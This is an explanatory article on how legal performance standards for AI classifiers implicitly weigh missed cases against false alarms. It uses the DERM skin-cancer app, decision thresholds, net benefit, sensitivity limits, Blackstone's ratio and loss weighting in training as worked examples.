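# Who sets the costs of missed cases and false alarms in legal performance standards for AI

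## What are error costs, and where do they enter a legal standard?

An error cost measures the harm that follows from a wrong decision. A system that answers yes-or-no questions (is this mole cancerous, will this borrower default, is that shape in the road a pedestrian) can miss a real case or raise a false alarm. These mistakes usually affect different people and do different amounts of harm, and engineers can nearly always make one rarer by accepting more of the other. So whoever writes a legal minimum for such a system's performance also decides, explicitly or not, how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case.

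That question is easy to overlook, as the skin-cancer app DERM shows. The software examines a photograph of a mole, taken through a magnifying lens, and returns a suspected diagnosis. When it won regulatory approval, the Associated Press headlined its report *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025). The maker, Skin Analytics, had put its accuracy in "ruling out cancer" at 99.8%, against 98.9% for dermatologists, in *DERM makes medical history as world’s first autonomous skin cancer detection system*. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) begin *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* with this claim and point out that a program that always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population, because melanoma is so rare.

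The 99.8% is a negative predictive value, the share of all-clears that are right, and not accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all answers that are right. It comes from NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper by the firm Edge Health. The paper covers 33,693 lesions that DERM assessed for England's National Health Service (NHS) between April 2022 and January 2024. DERM marked 26,944 of them as not melanoma, and 26,885 of those (99.8%) really were not. The figure leaves out every lesion that the software flagged, and it concerns only melanoma, although the company wrote "cancer" in its announcement.

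### The four outcomes

A yes-or-no test has four possible outcomes. In the NHS data they came out as follows:

- true positives, melanomas that DERM flagged as melanoma: 776
- false negatives, or missed cases, melanomas that it did not flag as melanoma: 59
- false positives, or false alarms, other lesions that it flagged as melanoma: 5,973
- true negatives, other lesions that it left alone: 26,885

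(Of the 59 missed cases, 19 went to a dermatologist anyway, because DERM took them for some other suspicious growth. The other 40 got no flag at all.)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 776 of 835, or 92.9%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone, here 81.8%. Prevalence is the share of real cases among everything it examines, here 2.5%. The app's overall accuracy is 82.1%. A program that answered "no" to every lesion would have scored 97.5% on the same data, about fifteen points higher than the app, while catching no real cases.

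The result looks absurd only because almost nobody thinks the two errors are equally bad. A false alarm means an unnecessary appointment, perhaps a biopsy, and weeks of worry. It also takes up dermatologists' time that people with psoriasis and other painful conditions are waiting for. A missed melanoma can kill. The cost ratio, R, is the cost of one false negative divided by the cost of one false positive. Plain accuracy counts both errors equally, which amounts to R = 1. DERM raised 5,973 false alarms and caught 776 melanomas, or about 7.7 false alarms for each melanoma caught, so it does better than the always-"no" program for anyone who sets R above 7.7 and worse for anyone who sets it lower.

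### What rarity does to false alarms

Sensitivity measures how well a system identifies cases, and specificity measures how well it identifies non-cases. The number of errors of each kind also depends on prevalence. The table shows results for 100,000 people given a better test than DERM, with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| Prevalence | Correct flags | Missed cases | False alarms | Share of flags that are false |
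|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 17% |
| 6% | 5,700 | 300 | 4,700 | 45% |
| 2.5% | 2,375 | 125 | 4,875 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 98% |

The test is the same in every row, but when real cases are rare, even a small error rate among the many non-cases produces far more false alarms than correct flags. The rate in the top row is close to the melanoma rate in the studies of diagnosis from photographs that Edge Health pooled. The 2.5% row matches the rate among the NHS patients, for whom only 11.5% of DERM's melanoma flags were correct.

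The 6% row uses the share of urgent skin referrals that turn out to be cancer, as given in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) by NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to adopt. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* counted over 650,000 such referrals in 2023/24. At that scale, one percentage point of sensitivity is about 390 people with cancer, and one percentage point of specificity is about 6,100 people without it. A rule that treats the two percentages as interchangeable therefore gives about 390 missed cancers the same weight as about 6,100 false alarms.

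Rarity has the opposite effect on the negative predictive value, making an all-clear look better. Edge Health's analysts proposed 99% as a sensible target for software of this kind, close to the 98.9% they had found for dermatologists at a similar prevalence. With the same number of correct all-clears as in their own data, that target would have allowed 271 missed melanomas, compared with DERM's 59, and sensitivity could have fallen to about 68%. The always-"no" program would meet the target in any group where fewer than 1% of lesions are melanomas. The analysts called the target a starting point and advised monitoring sensitivity and specificity alongside it. That is the right advice, because the target alone puts no limit on false alarms and only a loose one on missed cases.

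Comparison with a doctor is a harder test for the software than comparison with a program that does nothing. NICE's committee looked at a trial, DERM-003, in which DERM had a sensitivity of 96.0% for cancer and a specificity of 45.0%. Dermatologists who saw the patients in person had a sensitivity of 93.8% and a specificity of 77.4%. At those rates, in 1,000 lesions of which 60 were cancerous, DERM would find about 1.3 more cancers than the dermatologists and raise about 305 more false alarms. DERM would do better overall only if R, the cost of a missed cancer divided by the cost of a false alarm, were above roughly 230.

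That number is uncertain because the confidence intervals for the two sensitivities overlap, so the extra cancers may be noise, and DERM has had better specificity elsewhere. Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, pooled the published studies and found 96.1% sensitivity and 65.4% specificity. Using those figures with the same dermatologists' results lowers the break-even to about 80, though this compares doctors in one study with software in several. Better data can't settle whether 80 or 230 is too high, because that depends on the R someone chooses.

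### From a cost ratio to a decision threshold

Most such systems produce a score rather than a direct yes or no, and a score above the decision threshold counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. If R is known, the best threshold can be derived in a few lines.

Suppose a model gives a lesion the probability p of being cancer, and suppose its probabilities have good calibration: of all the lesions it puts at 20%, 20% turn out malignant. Count a false alarm as one unit of harm and a missed case as R units, and let correct decisions cost nothing. A flag does harm only if the lesion is benign, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Leaving the lesion alone does harm only if it is malignant, so the expected cost of that is p × R. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

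1 − p < p × R, which is the same as p > 1/(1 + R).

The threshold rests on the principle of choosing whichever answer has the lowest expected cost, which Elkan (2001) set out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) write the threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the two costs, and note that multiplying both costs by the same number does not change it. Whoever sets the threshold therefore only has to say how many needless appointments are as bad as one missed cancer, without putting a price in pounds on a life.

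The threshold is 25% when R = 3 and 5% when R = 19. R can also be below one. William Blackstone's eighteenth-century maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, if read as a ratio, gives R = 0.1 and a threshold of about 91%. R can also be calculated from a threshold t, using R = (1 − t)/t. A hospital that refers every lesion with more than a 10% chance of being cancer therefore implicitly treats one missed cancer as equivalent to nine false alarms.

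Both assumptions matter in practice. If the lesions that a model scores at 25% turn out malignant only 10% of the time, then a 25% threshold that seems to imply R = 3 actually implies R = 9. This can easily happen when a hospital uses a model built on one population for another where the disease is rarer. The assumption that correct decisions have no cost is easier to fix. A biopsy hurts even when it finds a cancer, so each error's cost should be the difference in cost between the wrong decision and the right one for the same patient, and the formula still holds when costs are measured this way.

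Classification software usually flags a case at 50% unless someone changes the setting, which treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad (R = 1). Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, describes a similar default at the earlier training stage, where scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, gives every class a weight of 1 unless the user changes it. Russell argues that leaving that default in place is itself a decision about which error is worse, and that no calculation can make that decision. Scikit-learn's developers now publish a worked guide to tuning the threshold to given costs, but the user still has to supply the costs.

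Error costs often never enter a legal standard. Russell reviewed validation reports for the risk-assessment tools that American justice agencies use to help decide whom to detain, divert or release, and found that they mostly gave measures of overall accuracy. The report on a youth assessment in Hennepin County does not mention false positives or false negatives, although a false positive there can lead to the detention of a young person who would not have been arrested again.

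Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that any single factor of this kind presupposes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial. Perhaps a death cannot be weighed this way, but a system that sorts lesions on a score still needs a threshold. With calibrated scores, every threshold implies a value of R, so leaving R unstated means using a value that no one has examined.

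### Four forms of weight in a legal text

A law can express the relative weight of missed cases and false alarms in four ways, the plainest of which is a stated ratio. A rule that one missed tumour counts as twenty false alarms would put the probability threshold for flagging a tumour at 1/21, a little under 5%, and anyone could check a product against it. An explicit number is also easy to attack, which may be why a legislator would prefer to avoid it.

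A legal standard can set error costs less openly through a pair of limits on the two error rates, such as a sensitivity of at least 95% and a specificity of at least 95%. Limits that a system must meet before anyone may use it are called acceptance limits. By the table above, a system that just meets both limits produces 4 false alarms for each missed case at a prevalence of 20%, and 39 at 2.5%. Equal percentages therefore allow unequal numbers of errors, and the ratio varies between clinics with different prevalence. If the law sets only one of the two limits, errors of the other kind don't count against the provider.

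A law can also prescribe a set of pass/fail tests, and the choice of tests then sets the weight. For example, a rule for automatic brakes might have ten trials in which an obstacle blocks the road and none in which the road is clear. A car that braked constantly would pass all ten. False alarms have no cost under this rule, so R is in effect infinite, although the rule contains no explicit value for it.

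The remaining form is an open word such as "appropriate" or "adequate", which has no R until someone supplies one. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy".

The missing number could come from the legislature, a regulator, a standards body, a court, the provider (the organisation that develops and sells the system) or the deployer (the organisation that uses it). For DERM, the provider and deployer both help set it. Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* lists the company's own goals, which are agreed with an advisory committee of dermatologists and health economists. They are 95% sensitivity for melanoma and for squamous cell carcinoma, and 90% for basal cell carcinoma, which seldom spreads. The list has no target for specificity.

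Hospitals then change the balance between missed cancers and false alarms by deciding whether a doctor rechecks the lesions DERM has cleared. NICE cites an estimate that this "second read" raises sensitivity from 95% to around 98%, and expects it to lower specificity. At two NHS trusts, the rechecking doctors overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM had proposed. NHS England suggests that hospitals consider starting with a second read and dropping it once they have confidence in how the system runs locally. It wants the check to continue for patients with black or brown skin while evidence for them is still limited. On NICE's figures, a hospital that drops the check would miss more cancers, but it would also raise fewer false alarms and free up dermatologists' time.

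## How is a system evaluated when the two errors do not count the same?

Once someone has chosen a cost ratio R, comparing two systems takes simple arithmetic. Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a condition. System A has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, so it misses 5 cases and raises 180 false alarms. System B has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so it misses 20 cases and raises 45 false alarms. B is right about 93.5% of people and A about 81.5%.

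### Expected cost

With one false alarm as the unit of cost, A costs 5R + 180 and B costs 20R + 45. B misses 15 more cases but raises 135 fewer false alarms, so the two cost the same when 15R = 135, which is R = 9. Above that, A is cheaper, despite its lower accuracy. Dividing the total by the number of people gives the expected cost per person:

expected cost = R × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

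The table gives totals for the 1,000 people, in units of one false alarm. It includes two policies that need no software at all.

| Policy | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost at R = 3 | Cost at R = 9 | Cost at R = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5 | 180 | 81.5% | 195 | 225 | 275 |
| System B | 20 | 45 | 93.5% | 105 | 225 | 425 |
| Flag everyone | 0 | 900 | 10% | 900 | 900 | 900 |
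| Flag no one | 100 | 0 | 90% | 300 | 900 | 1,900 |

B has the lowest weighted error of the four for any R between about 0.6 and 9, and A has the lowest for any R between 9 and 144. If a missed case is worse than 144 false alarms, the clinic should ignore both systems and send everybody for the follow-up test.

Accuracy, which implicitly sets R = 1, is still the usual measure in machine learning. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) had a language model read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, accuracy was reported in 55.8% at ICML (general machine learning), 61.3% at FAccT (fairness and accountability) and 33.6% at CHIL (health). The percentages are approximate because the team checked only a handful of papers by hand, but accuracy led every other measure at ICML and FAccT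 by too much for that to matter much.

### The ROC curve and its equal-cost lines

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every trade-off available with a scoring model between sensitivity, on the vertical axis, and the false positive rate, on the horizontal axis. Each decision threshold gives one point, and lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right. System A has a false positive rate of 20% and a sensitivity of 95%, while system B has a false positive rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 80%. They could be two different products or one product at two settings.

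Points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line. In the example, moving one percentage point to the right adds 9 false alarms, while moving one percentage point up prevents one missed case, which counts as much as R false alarms. Expected cost therefore stays the same along a line that rises 9/R percentage points for each percentage point it moves right. In general, the slope is the odds against the condition divided by R. Lines further up and to the left have a lower expected cost, and a model's best threshold is at the point where its curve touches the lowest-cost line it can reach.

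At R = 9 the slope is 1, and A and B lie on the same line. At R = 19 the lines are flatter, and A is on the lower-cost line. At R = 3 the lines are steeper, and B is on the lower-cost line.

Because the slope depends on prevalence, the better system can change from one clinic to the next even when everyone agrees on R. At a prevalence of 2.5%, the odds against the condition are 39 to 1, and A is better than B only if R exceeds 39. With R = 19, a regulator who prefers A for a hospital where 10% of patients have the condition should prefer B for a screening programme where 2.5% do.

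Some evaluators try to stay neutral by adding sensitivity and specificity. A and B tie at 175 on that sum, but they are equally good only at R = 9. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that choosing the threshold that maximises the sum implicitly sets the threshold equal to the prevalence. A 10% prevalence gives a 10% threshold and hence R = 9. The prevalence of the disease then determines the cost ratio, which should reflect how much harm each error does.

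### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical statisticians usually count gains instead of losses. Net benefit gives one point for each real case flagged, subtracts 1/R for each false alarm, and divides by the number of people examined:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives ÷ R) ÷ people examined

At R = 9, system A scores (95 − 20)/1,000 and system B scores (80 − 5)/1,000, which is 0.075 for both. At R = 19, A scores 0.086 and B scores 0.078. Flagging no one always scores zero, and a perfect system would score 0.1, the prevalence. An extra 0.001 is equivalent to finding one more case per 1,000 people with no more false alarms.

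A decision curve plots net benefit against the decision threshold, where each threshold corresponds to a value of R under the threshold formula (10% for R = 9, 5% for R = 19). It also shows the lines for flagging everyone and flagging no one, and a model is worth using only where its curve lies above both. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, proved that at any single threshold, the model with the highest net benefit also has the lowest expected cost. At a fixed R, the choice between the two measures therefore affects only how the results are presented.

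Van Calster and colleagues evaluated the ADNEX model, which estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between an advanced and a conservative operation. In data on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours, a 10% threshold produced 414 correct flags, 164 false alarms and 20 missed cancers. Compared with giving everyone the advanced operation, the model spared 296 women with benign tumours. At R = 9, the 20 missed cancers offset 180 of those spared operations, leaving a net gain of 116. Clinicians in different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to values of R from 19 down to 1.5, and ADNEX beat both simple policies across that range. This is about the best result a regulator can hope for, because it can approve the model without first settling the disagreement about R.

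The same data show how poor calibration can make a stated cost ratio give the wrong threshold. Malignant tumours were 23% more common than ADNEX predicted, so its probabilities were too low on average. With R = 9, a threshold of 6% minimised expected cost, whereas the formula gives 10% for a calibrated model. When the researchers corrected the probabilities, more women exceeded the 10% threshold, and accuracy and most similar summary scores became markedly worse, although the probabilities had improved.

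*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of the guidance, assesses whether 32 measures are "proper", meaning that wrong probabilities can't be expected to score better than the correct ones. Every measure based on counting right and wrong classifications fails this test unless the classification threshold is 50% or equals the prevalence. The guidance recommends always reporting a clinical utility measure, such as net benefit with a decision curve, alongside a calibration plot, the area under the ROC curve and a plot of the probabilities for each outcome.

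Few researchers report decision curves. A systematic review, *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes*, found them in 3 of 26 studies. Another, *Evaluating predictive performance, validity, and applicability of machine learning models*, found none among studies that predict which HIV patients will interrupt treatment. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* describes decision curves as the exception in heart surgery. It reports that in a large national comparison with a decision curve, machine learning had only a modest advantage over the established risk score. A regulator who wanted to apply an explicit R to these products would usually have to ask the makers for a new analysis.

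### Averaging over many cost ratios

When people can't agree on R, they may use a measure that doesn't seem to need it. The most popular is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. In the conference survey, 78.8% of the health papers with yes-or-no classifiers reported it.

But AUROC has cost ratios built into it. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that for a calibrated model, AUROC amounts to an average of expected cost over many thresholds, with the thresholds drawn from the model's own scores. A model that gives most patients scores near 5% is judged mostly at cost ratios (R) near 19, while a rival with more spread-out scores is judged at others, though nobody chose either set of weights. Flores and colleagues accept AUROC for one type of decision, where capacity fixes the number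 of flags, as with intensive-care beds, and that number varies between sites. In those decisions, the ranking of patients matters more than their exact probabilities.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a case, 0 for a non-case). Up to a constant factor, it too is an average of expected cost, with equal weight on every threshold from 0 to 100%. Half of that weight falls on thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm counts as worse than a missed case, which almost nobody believes about a cancer test. Only 5% of the weight falls between R = 9 and R = 19. Log loss, another common score, puts even more weight on extreme cost ratios at both ends.

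Melissa Assel and colleagues made this objection to the Brier score in 2017 and preferred net benefit at a few sensible thresholds. Flores and colleagues answer it by averaging over a limited range of thresholds. The user chooses the lowest and highest plausible thresholds, and the method moves any prediction outside that range to the nearer end. The average expected cost within the range is proportional to the Brier score of these trimmed predictions minus the Brier score that perfect predictions would get after the same trimming.

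The team tested this on breast cancer, where guidelines disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before she takes the preventive drug tamoxifen. The proposed thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%, which correspond to R between about 59 and 32. The team compared four models, one of them trained with a 2% threshold in mind. That model had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Within the plausible range, however, it was the best, with an average cost about 18% lower. None of the four ranked patients well (AUROC between 0.57 and 0.61), and the choice among them depended on which cost ratios were considered.

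Averaging over a sensible range of R still involves a value judgement because, as Millard and colleagues point out, the result depends on which error's cost stays fixed while R changes. Suppose half of the patients put R at 3 and the other half at 19. If they agree about how bad a missed case is and differ only about false alarms, system B has the lower average cost per 1,000 people, equal to about 29 missed cases against 40 for system A. If they agree about false alarms and differ about missed cases, A has the lower average cost, equal to 235 false alarms against 265 for B.

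Averaging net benefit holds the cost of a missed case fixed, whereas the Brier score holds the sum of the two costs fixed. Flores and colleagues defend the fixed sum for treatments with side effects. They argue that a patient who dreads the side effects loses more from a false alarm and gains less from a correct flag, by the same amount. Millard and colleagues reply, in effect, that this is a special case. If a clinic is choosing between lifestyle advice and lifestyle advice plus statins, the sum could stay fixed only if the statins did no additional good. The safest use of a range is therefore to check whether the same option wins throughout, a test that ADNEX passed. If the winner changes, anyone who averages over the range should say what they held fixed and why.

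Prevalence can be as uncertain as R, particularly when developers build a model on data with far more cases than a clinic will see. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, fix R and average over a plausible range of prevalence instead. Their example is a model that predicts death in intensive care, which had a higher AUROC for African American patients than for white patients. At equal prevalence, however, its predictions were less accurate for African American patients throughout the range, and it was badly calibrated for them. A single headline score would have hidden this problem, though the public data included too few African American patients to support a general conclusion.

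### Why a pair of limits is not a cost ratio

The minimum acceptable sensitivity and specificity define a rectangle in the top left corner of the ROC plot. A system passes if it falls inside the rectangle and fails otherwise, however close it is to the edge.

Suppose the limits are 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Systems A and B both pass. So does system C, which only just meets both limits, with the same 20 missed cases as B and the same 180 false alarms as A. A misses fewer cases than C, and B raises fewer false alarms. System D, with 79% sensitivity and 99% specificity, fails because it misses 21 cases, one more than C, even though it raises only 9 false alarms. Yet at R = 9, D has the lowest cost of the four: 198 units, compared with 225 each for A and B and 360 for C.

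A cost ratio allows a gain on one error to make up for a loss on the other, at a stated rate. With a limit on each error, a system that exceeds one limit fails however well it does on the other, and differences between systems within the limits do not affect the result. The maker of system C therefore has no legal reason to improve it, and a buyer who knows only that A, B and C all passed cannot tell which suits the clinic.

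Limits still have some advantages. An inspector can check two percentages without knowing R, and legislators who would never agree on R may agree on a minimum. A minimum sensitivity can also serve as a promise to people with the disease that no gain elsewhere should override. Van Calster and colleagues object that a demand for 90% sensitivity sounds reasonable but can require very different decision thresholds depending on prevalence and specificity, so it has "no decision-analytic basis". They are right about how the number is chosen, because deciding whether the minimum should be 80% or 95% requires asking how many false alarms the extra cases would bring and how many are acceptable. The promise may still be worth making once that question has been answered.

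### Fixing one error rate and minimising the other

A third approach is to set a limit on one kind of error and then find the system that makes the fewest errors of the other kind. Statisticians call it the Neyman–Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, whose theory of hypothesis testing works the same way. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) compares it with minimising all errors equally and with minimising a weighted sum of them. Medical statisticians were using the idea by 1950, but according to *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021) it reached machine-learning classification only in this century.

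The main argument for it, made by Huang (2026) in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, is that some harms of a wrong diagnosis, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to price precisely. A doctor who can't put a number on R may still be able to say that a test must find 95% of cancers.

If a rule requires sensitivity of at least 95%, system A qualifies and B does not, no matter how few false alarms B raises. If the rule instead caps the false positive rate at 5%, only B qualifies. Each rule rewards further reductions in the error it does not limit, whereas a pair of limits does not. For example, under the first rule, a system with A's sensitivity and 85% specificity would beat A because it raises 45 fewer false alarms.

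The approach doesn't state R, but its result implies a value for it. Suppose that raising A's sensitivity from 95% to 96% would lower its specificity from 80% to 75%. This would find one more case for every 45 additional false alarms, so a rule that requires 96% treats a missed case as at least 45 times as bad as a false alarm. The same rule would imply a different number with a different model or prevalence, so a legislature that fixes the sensitivity in effect makes R depend on the available technology.

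A system that meets the limit in its training data can also miss it on new patients. Huang studied a method that picks the combination of test results with the highest specificity among those reaching 95% sensitivity in the training data. On new patients, average sensitivity fell below 95%, because the method chooses whatever looked best in one sample, and part of that performance was luck. Huang's corrections aim either to hit 95% on average or to reach it with a specified high probability.

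If a legal text requires only "at least 95% sensitivity", it is unclear which of these applies. The difference is large in small trials. A system whose true sensitivity is exactly 95% will, by chance, miss more than 5 cases in about 38% of trials with 100 cases. A system whose true sensitivity is 90% will score at least 95% in about 6% of them.

### A ratio of costs is not a ratio of errors

R = 9 means that one missed case counts as much as nine false alarms. It is easily misread as requiring nine false alarms per missed case. System A makes 36 false alarms per missed case (180 to 5) and system B makes 2.25 (45 to 20), yet at R = 9 they are equally good. The number of each error also depends on prevalence and on how well the system tells cases from non-cases.

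Sometimes the two ratios are close, which makes the mistake harder to notice. At the threshold for R = 9, ADNEX made 164 false alarms and 20 misses, or 8.2 false alarms per miss. But almost half of the women in that sample had cancer. If only 10% had had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would have produced about 70 false alarms per miss.

Lawyers have argued over this confusion for decades because of Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many writers have derived from it a 91% threshold for conviction and expected that threshold to produce ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, accepts that a standard of proof can be a probability but shows that this probability does not determine the expected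 ratio of errors. A 91% standard can produce any ratio, depending on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and how many defendants are guilty.

Juries that follow the 91% standard can even make more wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals, the reverse of Blackstone's ratio. Suppose that 1,000 people stand trial and the juries' estimates are well calibrated. The juries judge 900 defendants 95% likely to be guilty and the other 100 only 5% likely. They convict the 900, of whom 45 are innocent, and acquit the 100, of whom 5 are guilty. They have made nine wrongful convictions for each wrongful acquittal, even though they applied the rule perfectly. If they had judged all 1,000 defendants 80% likely to be guilty, the same rule would have led them to acquit everyone, including 800 guilty people.

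In the notes, DeKay traces the mistake of equating the ratio of costs with the ratio of errors through many legal articles, and defends one judge accused of it. In *In re Winship* (1970), the United States Supreme Court case on proof beyond reasonable doubt, Justice Harlan wrote that the standard of proof should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. Critics at the *Harvard Law Review* read this as a prediction that there would be many more wrongful acquittals than wrongful convictions. DeKay replies that Harlan claimed only that a lower standard would shift the balance towards convicting the innocent, which is true. The Court has considered both ratios at different times, but by DeKay's account it has never equated them.

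The conclusion has held up. *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2012) also calls it "ill-conceived" to set the standard of proof from Blackstone's ratio of errors. Pi, Parisi and Luppi, in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, still want to calculate a percentage for jurors from the ratios that American judges have quoted. That can work if the judges meant the ratios as relative costs of the two errors, but "ten guilty men" on its face is a number of people.

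Cullerne Bown (2018), in *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification*, calls DeKay's argument unrefuted and uses the F-measure, a score from research on search engines, to compare criminal-justice policies. The F-measure leaves out true negatives, which in a court are the innocent people rightly acquitted. Its most common version, F1, was the only one of the 32 measures in the medical guidance that failed both of the guidance's tests.

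DeKay's distinction matters to anyone drafting a performance standard. A rule that allowed at most nine false alarms per missed case would reject system A, which has 36. The maker could comply without removing any false alarms, by missing 15 more cases. That would turn system A into system C, which has exactly nine false alarms per missed case but, at R = 9, a total cost 60% higher than A's.

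## How do the chosen weights change what a model does?

A developer who has chosen a cost ratio R can apply it after training, by moving the decision threshold to 1/(1 + R), or during training, by giving more weight to errors on real cases. Both methods would lead to the same decisions if models learned perfectly, but in practice they don't. The choice of method affects what the model learns and what its scores mean.

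### What a loss weight does to the odds

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the known answers. Under the usual log loss, a patient with the disease adds −log p to the total, where p is the model's predicted probability of disease, and a patient without it adds −log(1 − p). A loss weight w multiplies the loss from patients who have the disease.

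Suppose that a share q of some large group of patients has the disease, and that the model can't tell the members of the group apart. Their average loss is

−w × q × log p − (1 − q) × log(1 − p),

and it is lowest when

p/(1 − p) = w × q/(1 − q).

The model's output odds are therefore w times the true odds. For example, a true risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. With w = 9, the odds become 1 to 1, and the model outputs a risk of 50%.

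| True risk | Reported with w = 9 | Reported with w = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 5% | 32% | 84% |
| 10% | 50% | 92% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

These scores are badly calibrated, but the decisions can still be right. Applying the default 50% cut-off to the w = 9 scores flags exactly the patients whose true risk is above 10%, which is the correct threshold for R = 9. *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (Babii, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. It covers logistic regression, boosting and deep networks, and allows the costs to vary from person to person, as a lender's loss varies with the size of the loan.

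Reading a weighted score as a probability can apply the same cost ratio twice. Suppose a provider trains a model with w = 9, and a hospital that also believes in R = 9 sets the threshold at 10%. A reported 10% is a true risk of only about 1.2%, so the hospital is in effect working with R = 81, the square of the agreed ratio.

Anyone who knows w can undo the distortion by dividing the reported odds by w. Otherwise, the developer can recalibrate the model by fitting a correction on a group of patients who were not in the training data and in which the disease occurs at its natural rate.

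Developers often introduce such a weight without thinking about costs. When cases are rare, many developers copy them or discard non-cases until the training data has equal numbers of each. At a prevalence of 2.5%, this multiplies the predicted odds of disease by 39. With a 50% cut-off, the product then weights a missed case 39 times as heavily as a false alarm, purely because the disease is rare.

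How much this harms calibration depends on the type of model. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) cites simulations in which logistic regression models trained on balanced data strongly overestimated the risk of the rarer outcome, and other work in which standard recalibration did not fully correct this. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested tree ensembles (models that combine many decision trees) on five public datasets and found that weighting raised the calibration error only from 0.052 to 0.058. One likely reason is that a tree that keeps splitting until each branch holds only one class gives the same answer whatever the weight. Discarding non-cases did far more harm, but a single recalibration step brought the error back to roughly its original level.

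Recalibration also corrects only averages, not individual probabilities, as *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) points out, and more data doesn't remove this limit. Suppose a model assigns a 20% risk to every patient in two equally large groups whose true risks are 5% and 35%. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but a 10% threshold flags both groups, and no correction to the scores can separate them because all the patients have the same score.

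### When weighted training gives a better model

The intuitive argument for weighting errors during training is that a model should learn from their real costs. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this on chest X-rays, with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1 against every other finding. They trained some neural networks with that weight, and trained others without it and then applied the weight to their output probabilities using the odds formula.

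The networks trained without the weight did better even when the team judged them by the weighted loss. Their loss averaged 0.749 over five runs, against 0.805 for the networks trained with the weight. The unweighted networks also had lower average loss in the six other comparisons, which covered other lung and heart findings and everyday photographs. Their decisions improved less. For pneumonia the decision score rose from 0.292 to 0.309, and for two of the other X-ray findings it did not change.

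Autor and colleagues attribute the result to the weight's effect on the incentive to learn. With w = 99, a model minimizes its expected loss by reporting 96% for a patient with a 20% risk and 99% for a patient with a 60% risk. Telling those two patients apart hardly lowers the loss, so training does little to separate them.

The same arithmetic has the opposite effect at very low risks, where 0.5% becomes 33% and 2% becomes 67%. This matters because the threshold for R = 99 is 1%. Flores and colleagues note that a model can support the best decisions even if it is calibrated only at the threshold, as long as it puts everyone else on the correct side. A model too simple to be accurate everywhere may therefore do better if training concentrates on risks near the threshold.

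The weight used in training can change which information a model uses. Suppose the model for the clinic with 1,000 patients, where system A was more sensitive and system B more specific, can use only one of two yes-or-no blood tests. Test A has system A's error rates, and test B has system B's. Trained without a weight, the model uses test B, which gives the lower log loss. With w = 19, it uses test A, which has the lower total cost at R = 19 (275 units against 425). Moving the threshold of a model built on test B can't remove that difference, because the model doesn't use the information in test A.

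Scarce data can have a similar effect. If only a few hundred training examples are real cases, they make up so little of the unweighted loss that training may end before the model recognises them well. Weighting helps but adds no information, and it makes the model depend heavily on each of those few examples, including any mislabelled ones.

Experiments that seem to favour weighting often don't compare it with a threshold set from the same costs. In *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function*, Ho and Wookey (2020) set the cost of a missed case at $2,000 and of a false alarm at $100, so R = 20, and trained networks to find one rare digit among handwritten numerals. Weighted training produced on average 16.1 misses and 127.2 false alarms, at a cost of $2.81 per image. Ordinary training with the 50% cut-off produced 45.4 misses and 12.7 false alarms, at $5.78. Moving the threshold brought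 the cost down to $4.11, but they chose the threshold that maximised F1, a score that doesn't depend on the two costs. They did not try the threshold for R = 20, about 4.8%, so the experiment doesn't show that weighting beats a correctly placed threshold.

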